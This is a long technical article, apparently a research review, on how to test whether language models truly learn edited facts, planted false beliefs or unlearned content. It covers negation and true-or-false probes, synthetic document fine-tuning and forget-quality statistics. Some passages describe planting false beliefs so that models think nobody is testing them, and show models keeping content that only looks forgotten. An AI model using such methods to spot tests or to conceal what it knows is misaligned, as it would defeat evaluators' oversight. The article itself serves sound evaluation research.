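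For the same reason, the last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. To insert "is not English", the method searches for a change that makes the model write "English" after "is not". Nothing in this procedure trains the model to treat English as the wrong language. The result shows that these methods can't teach a negative statement, which matters for updates such as "this drug is not safe for some patients". It is little evidence about whether the model learned the meaning of an ordinary, positive edit.

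The failure also varies. On Wiki-Counterfact, another set of edits to false facts, only 4% to 8% of the negated questions produced the target on Llama-3, and 2% to 15% did on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. Strict matching can't fully explain these low rates, because the model edited with MEMIT produced exact matches for the same targets 77.5% of the time when asked normally.

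Candidate comparison gives a very different result on the same dataset. On 76% to 81% of Wiki-Counterfact's negated questions, the edited Llama-3 still gave the target a higher probability than the old answer. A model that had accepted the edit should favor the old answer, which would now be a correct way to complete "is not". The edit may therefore still be raising the target's probability, even when the model writes something else. But the ranking is hard to interpret without knowing what it was before the edit. Darrieux was French, so even an unedited model has good reason to rank the target, "English", above "French" after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not".

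### Unedited models also struggle with "not"

Liu and colleagues' tables contain no scores for unedited models, and later studies suggest that those scores would have been poor. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote 162 questions with and without a negation and put each into four templates. Six open models ranked the right answer above a wrong one on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. One failure was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

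In at least 95% of the pairs, the negation moved the models' probabilities towards the right answer, but often not far enough to change which answer was most probable. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which favours words associated with the negated concept. When they blocked much of that attention, Llama-3.1's score on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. So even an unedited model has the kind of shortcut that Liu and colleagues attribute to editing.

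*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the comparison that the audit needs. The study asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". In cases where the model had answered the plain question correctly, the models repeated that answer ("Madrid" in this example) 37% to 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%.

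Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest rate, at 71.1%, close to the 69.4% that Liu and colleagues found for CounterFact facts inserted into its predecessor with MEMIT. The comparison is rough because the questions and model versions differ, and Llama-3.1's rate ranged from 57% to 87% across four datasets. Still, this evidence suggests that an edited fact behaves much like one the model learned in its original training.

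Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Edits tend to produce very confident answers, as ROME's edits to GPT-J did, so a high repetition rate after editing might reflect that confidence rather than a special kind of shortcut.

The negated questions therefore need two baselines. Asking the unedited model the same questions shows how often it would have written the target anyway. Asking it negated questions about facts it already knows, and holds about as confidently as the edited model holds the edited facts, shows how often it repeats a known answer despite the negation. If the edited model does much worse on edited facts than the unedited model does on known ones, the edit is probably at fault. Without this comparison, the audit shows that edited models answer negated questions wrongly, but not that editing caused the errors.

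Other studies give better evidence for shortcuts. The CounterFact+ experiments, for example, did compare edited models with unedited ones. *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn* (2026) also reports that editing methods often score well by reproducing the target without replacing what the model had stored.

### True-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues' other test turns the edit into a statement without negation, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asks the model whether it is true or false. The right answer doesn't contain the word that the edit taught the model to produce, so an association between "Darrieux" and "English" shouldn't be enough to answer correctly.

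On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer 93.4% of the time after MEMIT edits but called only 37.3% of the statements true. Llama-3 did better, with 98.2% and 64.6%. The best true-or-false result on CounterFact was 76.5%, from Llama-3 edited with AlphaEdit, a method that tries to avoid changing existing knowledge. The gap between giving the new answer and calling it true therefore depends on the model as well as the method.

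Every statement in the test contains the edit's target, so the right answer is always "true". The paper's appendix defines accuracy as the share of statements the model calls true, and it describes no matched false statements. A model that called everything true after editing would get a perfect score. The instructions could also lower the score, because telling the model to be a strict fact-checker may make it less likely to call an unusual statement true.

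On MQuAKE, a dataset designed for multi-step questions, Qwen edited with a method called EMMET gave the new answer only 38.2% of the time but called 74.1% of the statements true. It may have recognised facts that it couldn't recall, or the edits may have made it more willing to answer "true" to anything. Testing the model on false statements would show which explanation is right.

Liu and colleagues' exclusion rule introduces another bias. They dropped statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, because these give no evidence of learning. But they kept statements that the model labelled true before and false afterwards, and counted them as failures. Suppose an unedited model labels 20 of 100 statements true and 80 false. After the edits, 60 of the 80 have changed to true, and 10 of the 20 have changed to false. Liu and colleagues' rule drops the 10 that stayed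 true and gives 60/90, or 67%. Dropping all 20, based only on the answers before the edits, gives 60/80, or 75%. The appendix doesn't give the number of excluded statements, so the effect on the published results is unknown.

The remedy for the missing false statements is to write them in the same form as the true ones and score the difference:

Discrimination = share of target statements called true − share of matched false statements called true

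A model that always gives the same answer, whether "true" or "false", has a discrimination of zero. If EMMET's model had also labeled 70% of false statements true, its discrimination would be only about 4 points.

The choice of false statement determines what the test can detect. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French" tests whether the new fact replaced the old one or the model now accepts both. The same statement with "German" is false both before and after the edit, so it more cleanly measures a general tendency to answer "true". A statement that Montesquieu's native language is English is a neighbour probe, which tests whether the edit has spread to another person.

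### Rules for writing positive probes

Editing research has been slow to adopt such tests. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), a paper from November, still calls success on the edit, success on paraphrases and locality the three standard metrics. For a tester who wants to know whether a model learned something, the audits and their weaknesses suggest these rules:

- **Test the model under the conditions in which people will use it.** The clinic's agent should have its normal instructions, write freely and stop by itself. The tester should score both its first answer and the whole reply, because an agent that gives the right threshold and then adds a wrong one has a different problem from an agent that never learned it.
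- **Check whether the reply takes the answer back.** *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) gives a judge model instructions for spotting replies that assert the new fact, then deny it and never return to it. String matching would accept "Call the surgeon at 38.5°C. No, that is incorrect."
- **Include cases in which the learned response is wrong.** These don't have to contain "not". If the rule is to call the surgeon at 38.5°C, the tester can ask about one patient with a temperature of 39.0°C and another with 37.4°C. An agent that has merely connected gallbladder surgery with calling the surgeon will get the second case wrong.
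- **Balance questions that have only two possible answers.** Half of the true-or-false statements should be false, and half of the yes-or-no questions should have the answer "no". The tester should report the two halves separately.
- **Put the same probes to the model without the update, once as it is and once with the fact in its prompt.** If the model fails even with the fact in front of it, the probe is too hard for that model and can't reveal much about the update.
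- **Decide which probes to drop from the baseline answers alone.** A rule that also depends on the answers after the update can raise or lower the score by itself.

The run with the fact in the prompt is particularly useful for negated questions. If the prompt says that Darrieux's mother tongue is English and Llama-3 still writes "English" after "is not", the failure shows a limit of the model. If Llama-3 avoids "English" when the fact is in the prompt but writes it after an edit, the edit is less useful than stating the fact in the prompt.

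## Implanted beliefs: does a new fact hold up in reasoning and under challenge?

A model can give the new answer to every direct question and still drop it as soon as someone disputes it, or never use it in a task that depends on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for both failures. They planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways and measured *belief depth*, the degree to which a planted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. AI safety researchers want to plant such facts for several reasons, including to test how a model acts when it believes that nobody is testing it.

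### Training on synthetic documents

The most successful of the three methods was *synthetic document fine-tuning*, or SDF. One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The procedure for such a fact is:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and some consequences.
2. Have a language model think of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then write and revise them.
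3. Train the model on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Each document starts with a short marker. The model sees the marker but isn't trained to produce it, so it learns to bring up the subject after the marker and not everywhere else. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained models mentioned the planted fact where it didn't belong. One model, trained on a false story about the approval of the ALS drug Relyvrio, brought up the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The two precautions made these mentions less common but didn't eliminate them. A neighbour probe scored only for correctness could miss them, because the rest of the answer may be correct.

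The other two methods were prompting and AlphaEdit, the editing method from the previous section. For prompting, the researchers used the best of 20 system prompts written by Claude. AlphaEdit takes single-sentence edits, so they had to break each description into many of them. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was designed for simpler facts.

They planted 24 facts of four kinds. The "cutoff" is the date at which the model's original training data ends.

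| Kind | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

In a side experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. Telling a model to disregard a document may therefore have no effect if the developer trains on that document in the ordinary way.

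### Three tests of depth

The first test is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. For the cake fact, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The question doesn't mention baking temperatures, but they affect the answer because hotter ovens wear out sooner. They also asked the model to write code for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false world or the real one.

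The second test measured resistance to challenge. In one version, the researchers used a system prompt that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, then asked an ordinary question about the planted fact. They also asked models to find the error in a text that contained the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

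The third test uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by these activations. (The literature also calls such a classifier a "probe", in a different sense of the word.) They then gave the model a question about the equation for gravity, answered once with the inverse cube law and once with the inverse square law. The planted fact passes if the classifier labels the inverse cube answer true and the inverse square answer false.

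A stricter version used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true facts planted in it. The classifier trained on examples of planted facts and had to judge one it hadn't seen. These were the results:

| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except on egregious facts | Belief drops sharply | Fools the ordinary classifier but not the strict one |
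| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Less like genuine knowledge |
| SDF | Good, except on egregious facts | Mostly holds, except on some egregious facts | Fools the ordinary classifier; the strict one misses all after-cutoff facts and 3 of 5 before-cutoff facts |

The plausibility of a false fact mattered about as much as the method used to implant it. The probability that the unmodified model assigned to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The real events after the cutoff were surprising, so the unmodified model often already favoured the false version, in which they hadn't happened. A high score on those facts is therefore weak evidence that the training had an effect.

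The scoring also dropped replies that the judge found ambiguous. If 60 of 100 replies are ambiguous, 30 fit the false world and 10 fit the real one, the model scores 75%, although it clearly used the fact in only 30 replies. The scores also leave out refusals. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the unmodified model declined to answer half the time and the trained one a fifth of the time. It is safer to keep every question in the denominator and report ambiguous replies separately.

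Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief in the planted facts. Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The model changed its position during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. This could mean that the beliefs are deep or, as the researchers point out, only that nobody has trained these models to question their own beliefs.

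A model's belief can also depend on how the question is asked. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs, which makes measurement the core problem. If so, a single score for "belief" can't capture all of those tendencies.

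Direct questions were the least informative. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description did about as well on them as one trained on varied documents, but much worse on related tasks. The researchers attribute this to varied documents forcing the model to connect the fact with the rest of its knowledge. Another possibility is that 40,000 varied documents cover many of the related tasks. If some of them discuss oven wear, for example, the maintenance question tests recall. A tester can check this by searching the training documents for the consequences that the probes cover.

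Wider spread to related tasks isn't guaranteed either. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on downstream tasks or loosely related questions. This doesn't contradict the result for oven temperatures, because sentiment is different from a fact, but together the two results show that testers have to measure spread rather than assume it.

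In the clinic example, a patient might challenge the agent by saying, "I read online that you only call the surgeon at 39.5°C." An agent that gives way has learned the threshold too weakly. But the agent must still accept a new threshold from the clinic's doctors, so a test of robustness needs both an unsupported objection and a legitimate correction.

### Facts stated in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by its fact in the tags, and then tested the model on facts it hadn't been trained on. A reply counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. They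 calculated the belief rate as a share of all replies.

On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was about 76% on new facts from that generator and about 60% on facts from two public datasets.

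The harder tests used questions such as these, with the prompt stating that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas:

- An estimate: "Roughly how many meters above sea level would you estimate Canada's capital sits?"
- An adversarial question, which says that New York is on the Atlantic coast and asks for the best ferry routes for seeing its skyline.
- Push-back, in which the user asks about the fact, says that reliable sources contradict it, and then tells the model to correct itself.

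The model came close to models trained with SDF on the single fact when answering estimates and causal questions, except for events after the cutoff. It was weaker elsewhere. SDF models did better on adversarial questions for all four kinds of fact. Under push-back, the model still asserted the fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. It also did poorly on egregious facts here, and on practical tasks it often named the prompt as its source.

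The model was weak on events after the cutoff in every test, even though it had no earlier knowledge that contradicted them. Sutradhar and Roger think it attributes such a fact to the prompt because it knows nothing else about the event. The larger Qwen3.6-27B had a related problem. It acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but it usually cited the prompt when it did, and it acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

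A model can too easily give the expected answer to some of the questions without believing the new fact. In one example, the prompt stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the question was how many years separated Facebook's founding from Python's creation "based on this account". Any model that follows the prompt should answer 11, whatever it believes.

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised how often the model stood by the fact when challenged to 55%. But the training rewarded nearly the same behavior that the test measures, so the model may just have learned not to mention its source, as they acknowledge.

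They therefore looked inside the model with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words it points towards. At the end of a false fact, the lens's top ten words for the original model included an average of 0.53 words such as "false" or "mistaken", compared with 0.01 for a true fact. After the document training, both figures were 0.01.

That looks like belief, but there are two reasons for caution. The same model abandoned the fact in about half of the push-back conversations, and its lens readings didn't predict which facts it would abandon (the correlation was 0.03). The training also lowered the reading for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may have dampened the model's signal for falsehood in general.

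SDF had a worse side effect of this kind. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, were real. The original Qwen3-8B gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Models trained with SDF on a single false fact gave it 34%, and the model that takes facts from its prompt gave it 12%. MMLU and two other general exams showed no clear damage from the prompt-based training, so invented names are easy and useful control probes.

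### Questions whose answer follows from the new fact

Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether models can draw conclusions from edited facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question follow from it:

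| What the question tests | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Facts about the new object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Routes through another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Other names | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | Yes |
| Other correct answers | Is Tyka Nelson Prince's sibling? | No |
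| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The editing methods of the time failed most of these tests, and putting the edit in the prompt did best. *MQuAKE* (2023) focused on questions that need several steps. On GPT-J, all the editing methods it tested did much better on two-step questions than on longer ones.

A typical chain starts from the update that Rishi Sunak has become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, as happened in 2022. The final question is "Who is the wife of the UK Prime Minister?" The model has to go through two steps:

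1. Who is the Prime Minister? Rishi Sunak, from the update.
2. Who is Rishi Sunak's wife? Akshata Murty, from the model's old knowledge.

A wrong final answer could mean that the update failed, that the model never learned the second fact or has lost it, or that it has both facts but didn't connect them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores each step and the full question separately for this reason.

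Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, show how large the gap can be on a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Their own method writes a short story around each new fact and lets the model answer multi-step questions with the story in its prompt. It then trains the same model to give those answers without the story. These are some of their results on MQuAKE's false facts, in per cent:

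| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Neighbouring facts | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, immediate answer | 97.6 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit, reasoning first | 35.5 | 28.3 | 80.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning, immediate answer | 100 | 100 | 52.7 | 23.7 |
| Gao and colleagues' method, reasoning first | 97.9 | 96.7 | 87.1 | 83.0 |

Poor reasoning only partly explains the 17.6%. AlphaEdit's model recalled a reworded fact 72% of the time, and some questions depend on as many as four edited facts. Even with perfect reasoning, it would answer only about 27% (0.72⁴) of the four-fact questions. The fine-tuned model recalled every new fact but only 52.7% of neighbouring facts, down from 96.5% before editing, and multi-step questions need old facts as well as new ones.

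Reasoning aloud made AlphaEdit's edits much less effective. In another case Gao and colleagues describe, an edited model correctly recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, but then called this "fictional" during its reasoning and went back to its earlier knowledge. Their method worked well on more realistic updates, such as an invented person becoming a company's chief executive, even without training on reasoning. A false fact gives a clean baseline, but an absurd one makes the reasoning test harder than a real update would, so a test threshold of 38.3°C is better than one of 45°C.

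Gao and colleagues' method has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on multi-step questions. But it scored almost the same, 82.8%, on question templates it hadn't seen, so memorised templates can't explain much of its success. They also noticed that the model occasionally applied the new knowledge where it didn't belong.

### Are the consequences part of the instruction?

Suppose an update instruction says to learn one fact. If the model then changes its answer about something that follows from that fact, it has either understood the update or gone beyond it. Researchers disagree about which, and the choice can reverse a ranking. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports SDF experiments on two small Llama models, using a classifier on their activations to estimate how likely each model thought a statement was. After training on the cake fact, the 8-billion-parameter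 model's estimate for the fact itself rose by 0.38, while its average for related statements fell by 0.02. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rises were 0.53 and 0.27. The larger model was either more precise or less able to draw conclusions. (The smaller one also changed its estimates for unrelated statements, so some of its apparent reasoning may be plain spill-over.)

Cohen and colleagues hold that editing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. A model that says Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami but still places him in the French league contradicts itself, and most users who supply a fact want to be able to use it. If the clinic's agent recites the 38.5°C rule but tells a patient with a temperature of 39°C to wait, it hasn't learned what the doctors wanted.

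One argument for reading the instruction narrowly is that it named only one fact, and nobody has reviewed the others that might change. The model combines the new fact with its other beliefs, some of which are wrong, and can reach conclusions that the user would have rejected. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" mainly for unwanted side effects, while RippleEdits uses it for desired changes, so a reported reduction in ripple effects may be a success or a failure depending on the definition.

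A deeper objection is that a new fact often has no single correct set of consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the update doesn't specify which. The conclusions also depend on the model's prior beliefs, so two models can reasonably draw different ones from the same fact. If the new fact is as strange as the moon being made of cheese, nobody can list its consequences.

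RippleEdits has this problem too. Under its rules, Prince's mother stays the same when he gains a sibling. That seems right, but the edit doesn't specify whether the new sibling shares his mother or only his father.

To test an edit's consequences, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on an artificial set of facts and calculated the probability that an ideal reasoner, following the rules of probability, would give each related fact after the edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from these. This method gives an exact standard, but only in a small world where the researchers know everything the model has read. Slocum and colleagues instead make the right answers well defined by writing the missing details into their description, such as whether the length of a year on Earth changes under the inverse cube law. But the model may then have read the answer in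 training instead of working it out.

Testers can resolve much of the dispute by separating consequences that follow with certainty from those that are only likely. In the Llama experiments, one statement related to the new dwarf planet was that schools had updated their science curricula. A new discovery makes that a little more likely but doesn't imply it. It makes sense to accept either answer on such questions, and to require a particular answer only when it must follow from the new fact and something the model already knows.

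A probe set can record this choice with a label for each question. For the edit that moves Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow, the labels might be:

| Question | What else the answer depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| In which country are the university's headquarters? | Glasgow is in the United Kingdom | Must change |
| In which language does the university teach? | Nothing that settles it | Open |
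| In which city is AnadoluJet based? | Nothing in the edit | Must stay |

The tester should ask about the second column before the update, because a model that doesn't know where Glasgow is can't be expected to name the new country. "Must change" questions are positive probes, but they need a separate score, since a model can learn a fact without being able to reason from it. "Must stay" questions are control probes. Open questions shouldn't count toward either score, but their answers are worth reading for signs that the model has started to mention Glasgow everywhere.

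An update instruction can also specify whether the model should learn a fact's consequences, with wording such as "learn only this" or "learn this and whatever follows from it". If a consequence falls under a topic the user told the model to ignore, the exclusion should take precedence, because the user stated it and only implied the consequence. If the instruction doesn't specify and readers might reasonably disagree, the tester can publish scores under both readings, using the "must change" questions as positive probes in one and as controls in the other.

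## Ignored or only unspoken: fictional authors and the contents of memory

A model that passes every ignore probe may still have stored the excluded content. The clinic's agent might have learned the old painkiller dose and just not mention it until a differently worded question or next month's update brings it back. Researchers have faced this problem for years in *unlearning*, which tries to remove particular content from a model that has already learned it. An update instruction is meant to keep the model from learning the content in the first place, but the tester has the same difficulty telling whether the content is missing or only unspoken.

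### Two hundred authors who don't exist

For *TOFU*, a test of unlearning methods, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The researchers fine-tuned language models on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (the *forget set*) and still remember the others (the *retain set*).

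Facts about invented people let an evaluator separate new knowledge from old without contradicting anything the model already learned. CounterFact's false facts compete with true ones. If a model instructed to ignore the sentence about Glasgow answers that Gazi University is in Ankara, it may still have stored Glasgow but assigned Ankara a higher probability. No model has prior knowledge of the fictional author Carmen Montenegro's genre, so no older answer can compete with the new one or hide a leak. The clinic could likewise put an invented painkiller in its test transcripts, which would also avoid the problem of an old dose that happens to match the textbooks.

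A model can sometimes guess invented facts. In a trial set of 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and often used words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model with similar tendencies could have guessed some of the answers. For the final set, Maini and colleagues chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took title words from real books. Some clues remain. For example, an author born in Kuwait City has the surname Al-Kuwaiti.

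Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious problem in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about the benchmark's fictional authors. Its accuracy also rose on held-out questions about other people, which would be impossible if the fictional authors had nothing in common. The model may have picked up patterns in how GPT-4 writes right and wrong answers.

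### A reference model that never saw the forgotten authors

Because of such patterns, a model that has seen no authors at all is a poor baseline. Maini and colleagues used a better one, a *reference model* fine-tuned in the same way but only on the retain set. It has learned the question format and what the authors have in common, and lacks only information specific to the forgotten authors. If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from this one.

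To compare the two, they calculate a *truth ratio* for every question about the forgotten authors:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) / P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length)

The length is the number of tokens. The exponent turns a whole answer's probability into a typical probability per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. The average covers five wrong answers on the same template, such as "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance". The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of its exact original wording.

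Suppose the unlearned model gives the right answer a probability of 0.50 per token and the wrong ones an average of 0.30. Its truth ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, so the right answer is still more probable. If the reference model gives 0.40 and 0.36, its ratio is 0.9. These ratios are realistic. In *Nullify* (2026), the ratios of a model trained on all the authors peaked at 0.56 to 0.58, and those of the reference centred on about 0.9. Even the reference is slightly below 1, which suggests that the right answers are a little more plausible than the wrong ones to a model that never saw them. Without the reference, a tester might mistake a ratio slightly below 1 for a leak.

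One ratio proves little, so Maini and colleagues compare the full sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of a model's ratios that are x or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the two models:

D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here is an example with five questions:

| Model | Truth ratios, in ascending order |
|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.95 |
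| Reference | 0.65, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 |

At x = 0.60, F is 3/5 for the unlearned model and 0 for the reference. No other value of x gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6. With n ratios from one model and m from the other, the approximate p-value is

p = 2 × exp(−2D² × nm / (n + m))

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Here it is about 0.33, so five questions aren't enough to tell the models apart. With 40 questions per model and the same gap, the p-value would be about one in a million.

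Maini and colleagues call the p-value *forget quality* and count a method as successful if its p-value is above 0.05. None of the four simple methods they tried exceeded that threshold with the smallest forget set. Some did with larger sets, but by then the models were too damaged to use.

### Why a high p-value is weak evidence

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. By the formula above, a gap of D = 0.15 gives a p-value of 0.81 with 40 questions (two authors) and 0.0002 with 400 (20 authors). A method could therefore pass a short test and fail a long one even if it forgot equally well in both. A tester should report D next to the p-value and compare methods only on the same number of questions.

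The test can also miss a few complete leaks. If a model leaks on 10 of 400 questions and otherwise matches the reference, D can't exceed 10/400, or 0.025, but it would have to be about 0.096 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. For the clinic, ten answers giving old doses would be a serious failure, so the tester should also compare the models question by question and read the answers that differ most.

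A broken model may also pass the test. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to right and wrong answers, as the reference does. In their check, a model with random weights failed clearly, with a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁹. But *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports a method that passed with a p-value of 0.58 after its model had collapsed. Forget quality is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how well the model still works, which in TOFU covers questions about the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge.

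### Building the same control for an update

Developers who need unlearning in practice seldom have a reference model. If they could get one, they wouldn't need unlearning, as *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) observes. An update is much easier to repeat, so the rerun described in the section on user preferences can serve as the reference:

Real update: M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

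Reference: M_t′ = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t′)

D_t′ is the document without the excluded lines. It is the ideal control for ignore probes in general, because the two states differ only in whether the model received the excluded content.

Suppose the clinic's tester measures the probability that the agent gives to the old dose:

| State of the agent | Probability of the old dose |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% |
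| After updating on the trimmed transcript | 8% |
| After updating on the full transcript | 20% |

The excluded lines account for 12 points of the rise. The other 3 come from the rest of the transcript, perhaps because any conversation about recovery from surgery makes painkiller doses more likely. A tester who used only the first baseline would count all 15 points as a leak.

TOFU's data show that this distinction matters. On questions about 20 forgotten authors, Maini and colleagues compared the reference, which had learned about the other 180, with the original Llama-2-7B, which had learned about none. Neither had seen the 20 authors, yet the test told them apart with a p-value of 0.003. (The paper's caption describes the two as indistinguishable, but that holds only for the smallest forget set, where the p-value was 0.17.)

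The trimmed document needs some care:

- The tester has to delete indirect clues as well, such as how long a box of tablets lasts. Otherwise the comparison will show no leak, because both versions of the agent can work out the dose.
- A shorter document may change how well the model stores everything else. MemoryLLM, for example, writes 256 vectors per layer however long the document is. Replacing the excluded lines with harmless ones of similar length avoids this.
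- Updates can vary by chance, so the tester should make several references and see how much they differ from each other. Maini and colleagues' references, trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors, were very similar on forgotten authors, with p-values between 0.77 and 0.99.

TOFU's division between what to forget and what to keep is also easier than the one in most update instructions, because the model must forget everything about a given person. Maini and colleagues left removing single facts for later work. A clinic that wants a model to learn the fever rule but not the dose from the same phone call needs documents in which one invented patient or drug has both facts to learn and facts to ignore.

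### Same answers, different contents

Even a perfect match with the reference shows only that the two models give the same answers. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much this leaves out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean text and an otherwise identical reference on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's predictions on both languages until the two almost perfectly agreed, so its outputs suggested that it no longer knew Korean.

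When Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the reference did. Imitation training alone couldn't explain this, because a third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The bilingual model must have kept something useful from its original training. The experiment gave the same result for arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the content to remove.

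*Nullify* supports a similar point with a method that involves no training. It adjusts the model's activations while the model answers, so the weights still hold whatever they held before. Its forget quality was nevertheless 0.96 for 10 forgotten authors and 0.58 for 20, both far above the threshold. That result may be enough for a chatbot's operator, but it doesn't show what someone with a copy of the weights could find.

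In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable 12 unlearning scores are. They trained 30 models on material that contained the facts about the forgotten authors and 30 on similar material without them. For each score, they calculated how often it would rank a random model from the first group above one from the second (guessing would give 0.5). The truth ratio did best, at 0.95. ROUGE, which measures word overlap and so can give a high score to an answer that gets the fact wrong, reached 0.79.

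These 60 models had either learned the facts or never seen them, so the comparison doesn't cover facts that a model has learned and then hidden. For that, Dorna and colleagues took models that appeared to have forgotten the authors and retrained them on the forgotten material, along with a reference:

r = change in the reference's score / change in the unlearned model's score

If r is 1 or more, the unlearned model regained the facts no faster than a model that had never seen them. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 on this test (values above 1 count as 1). The metric that did best overall, which measures how much of an answer a model can complete given the beginning, scored 0.68. The truth ratio is therefore very good for detecting whether a model was trained on something, but much less good for detecting whether unlearning has removed it.

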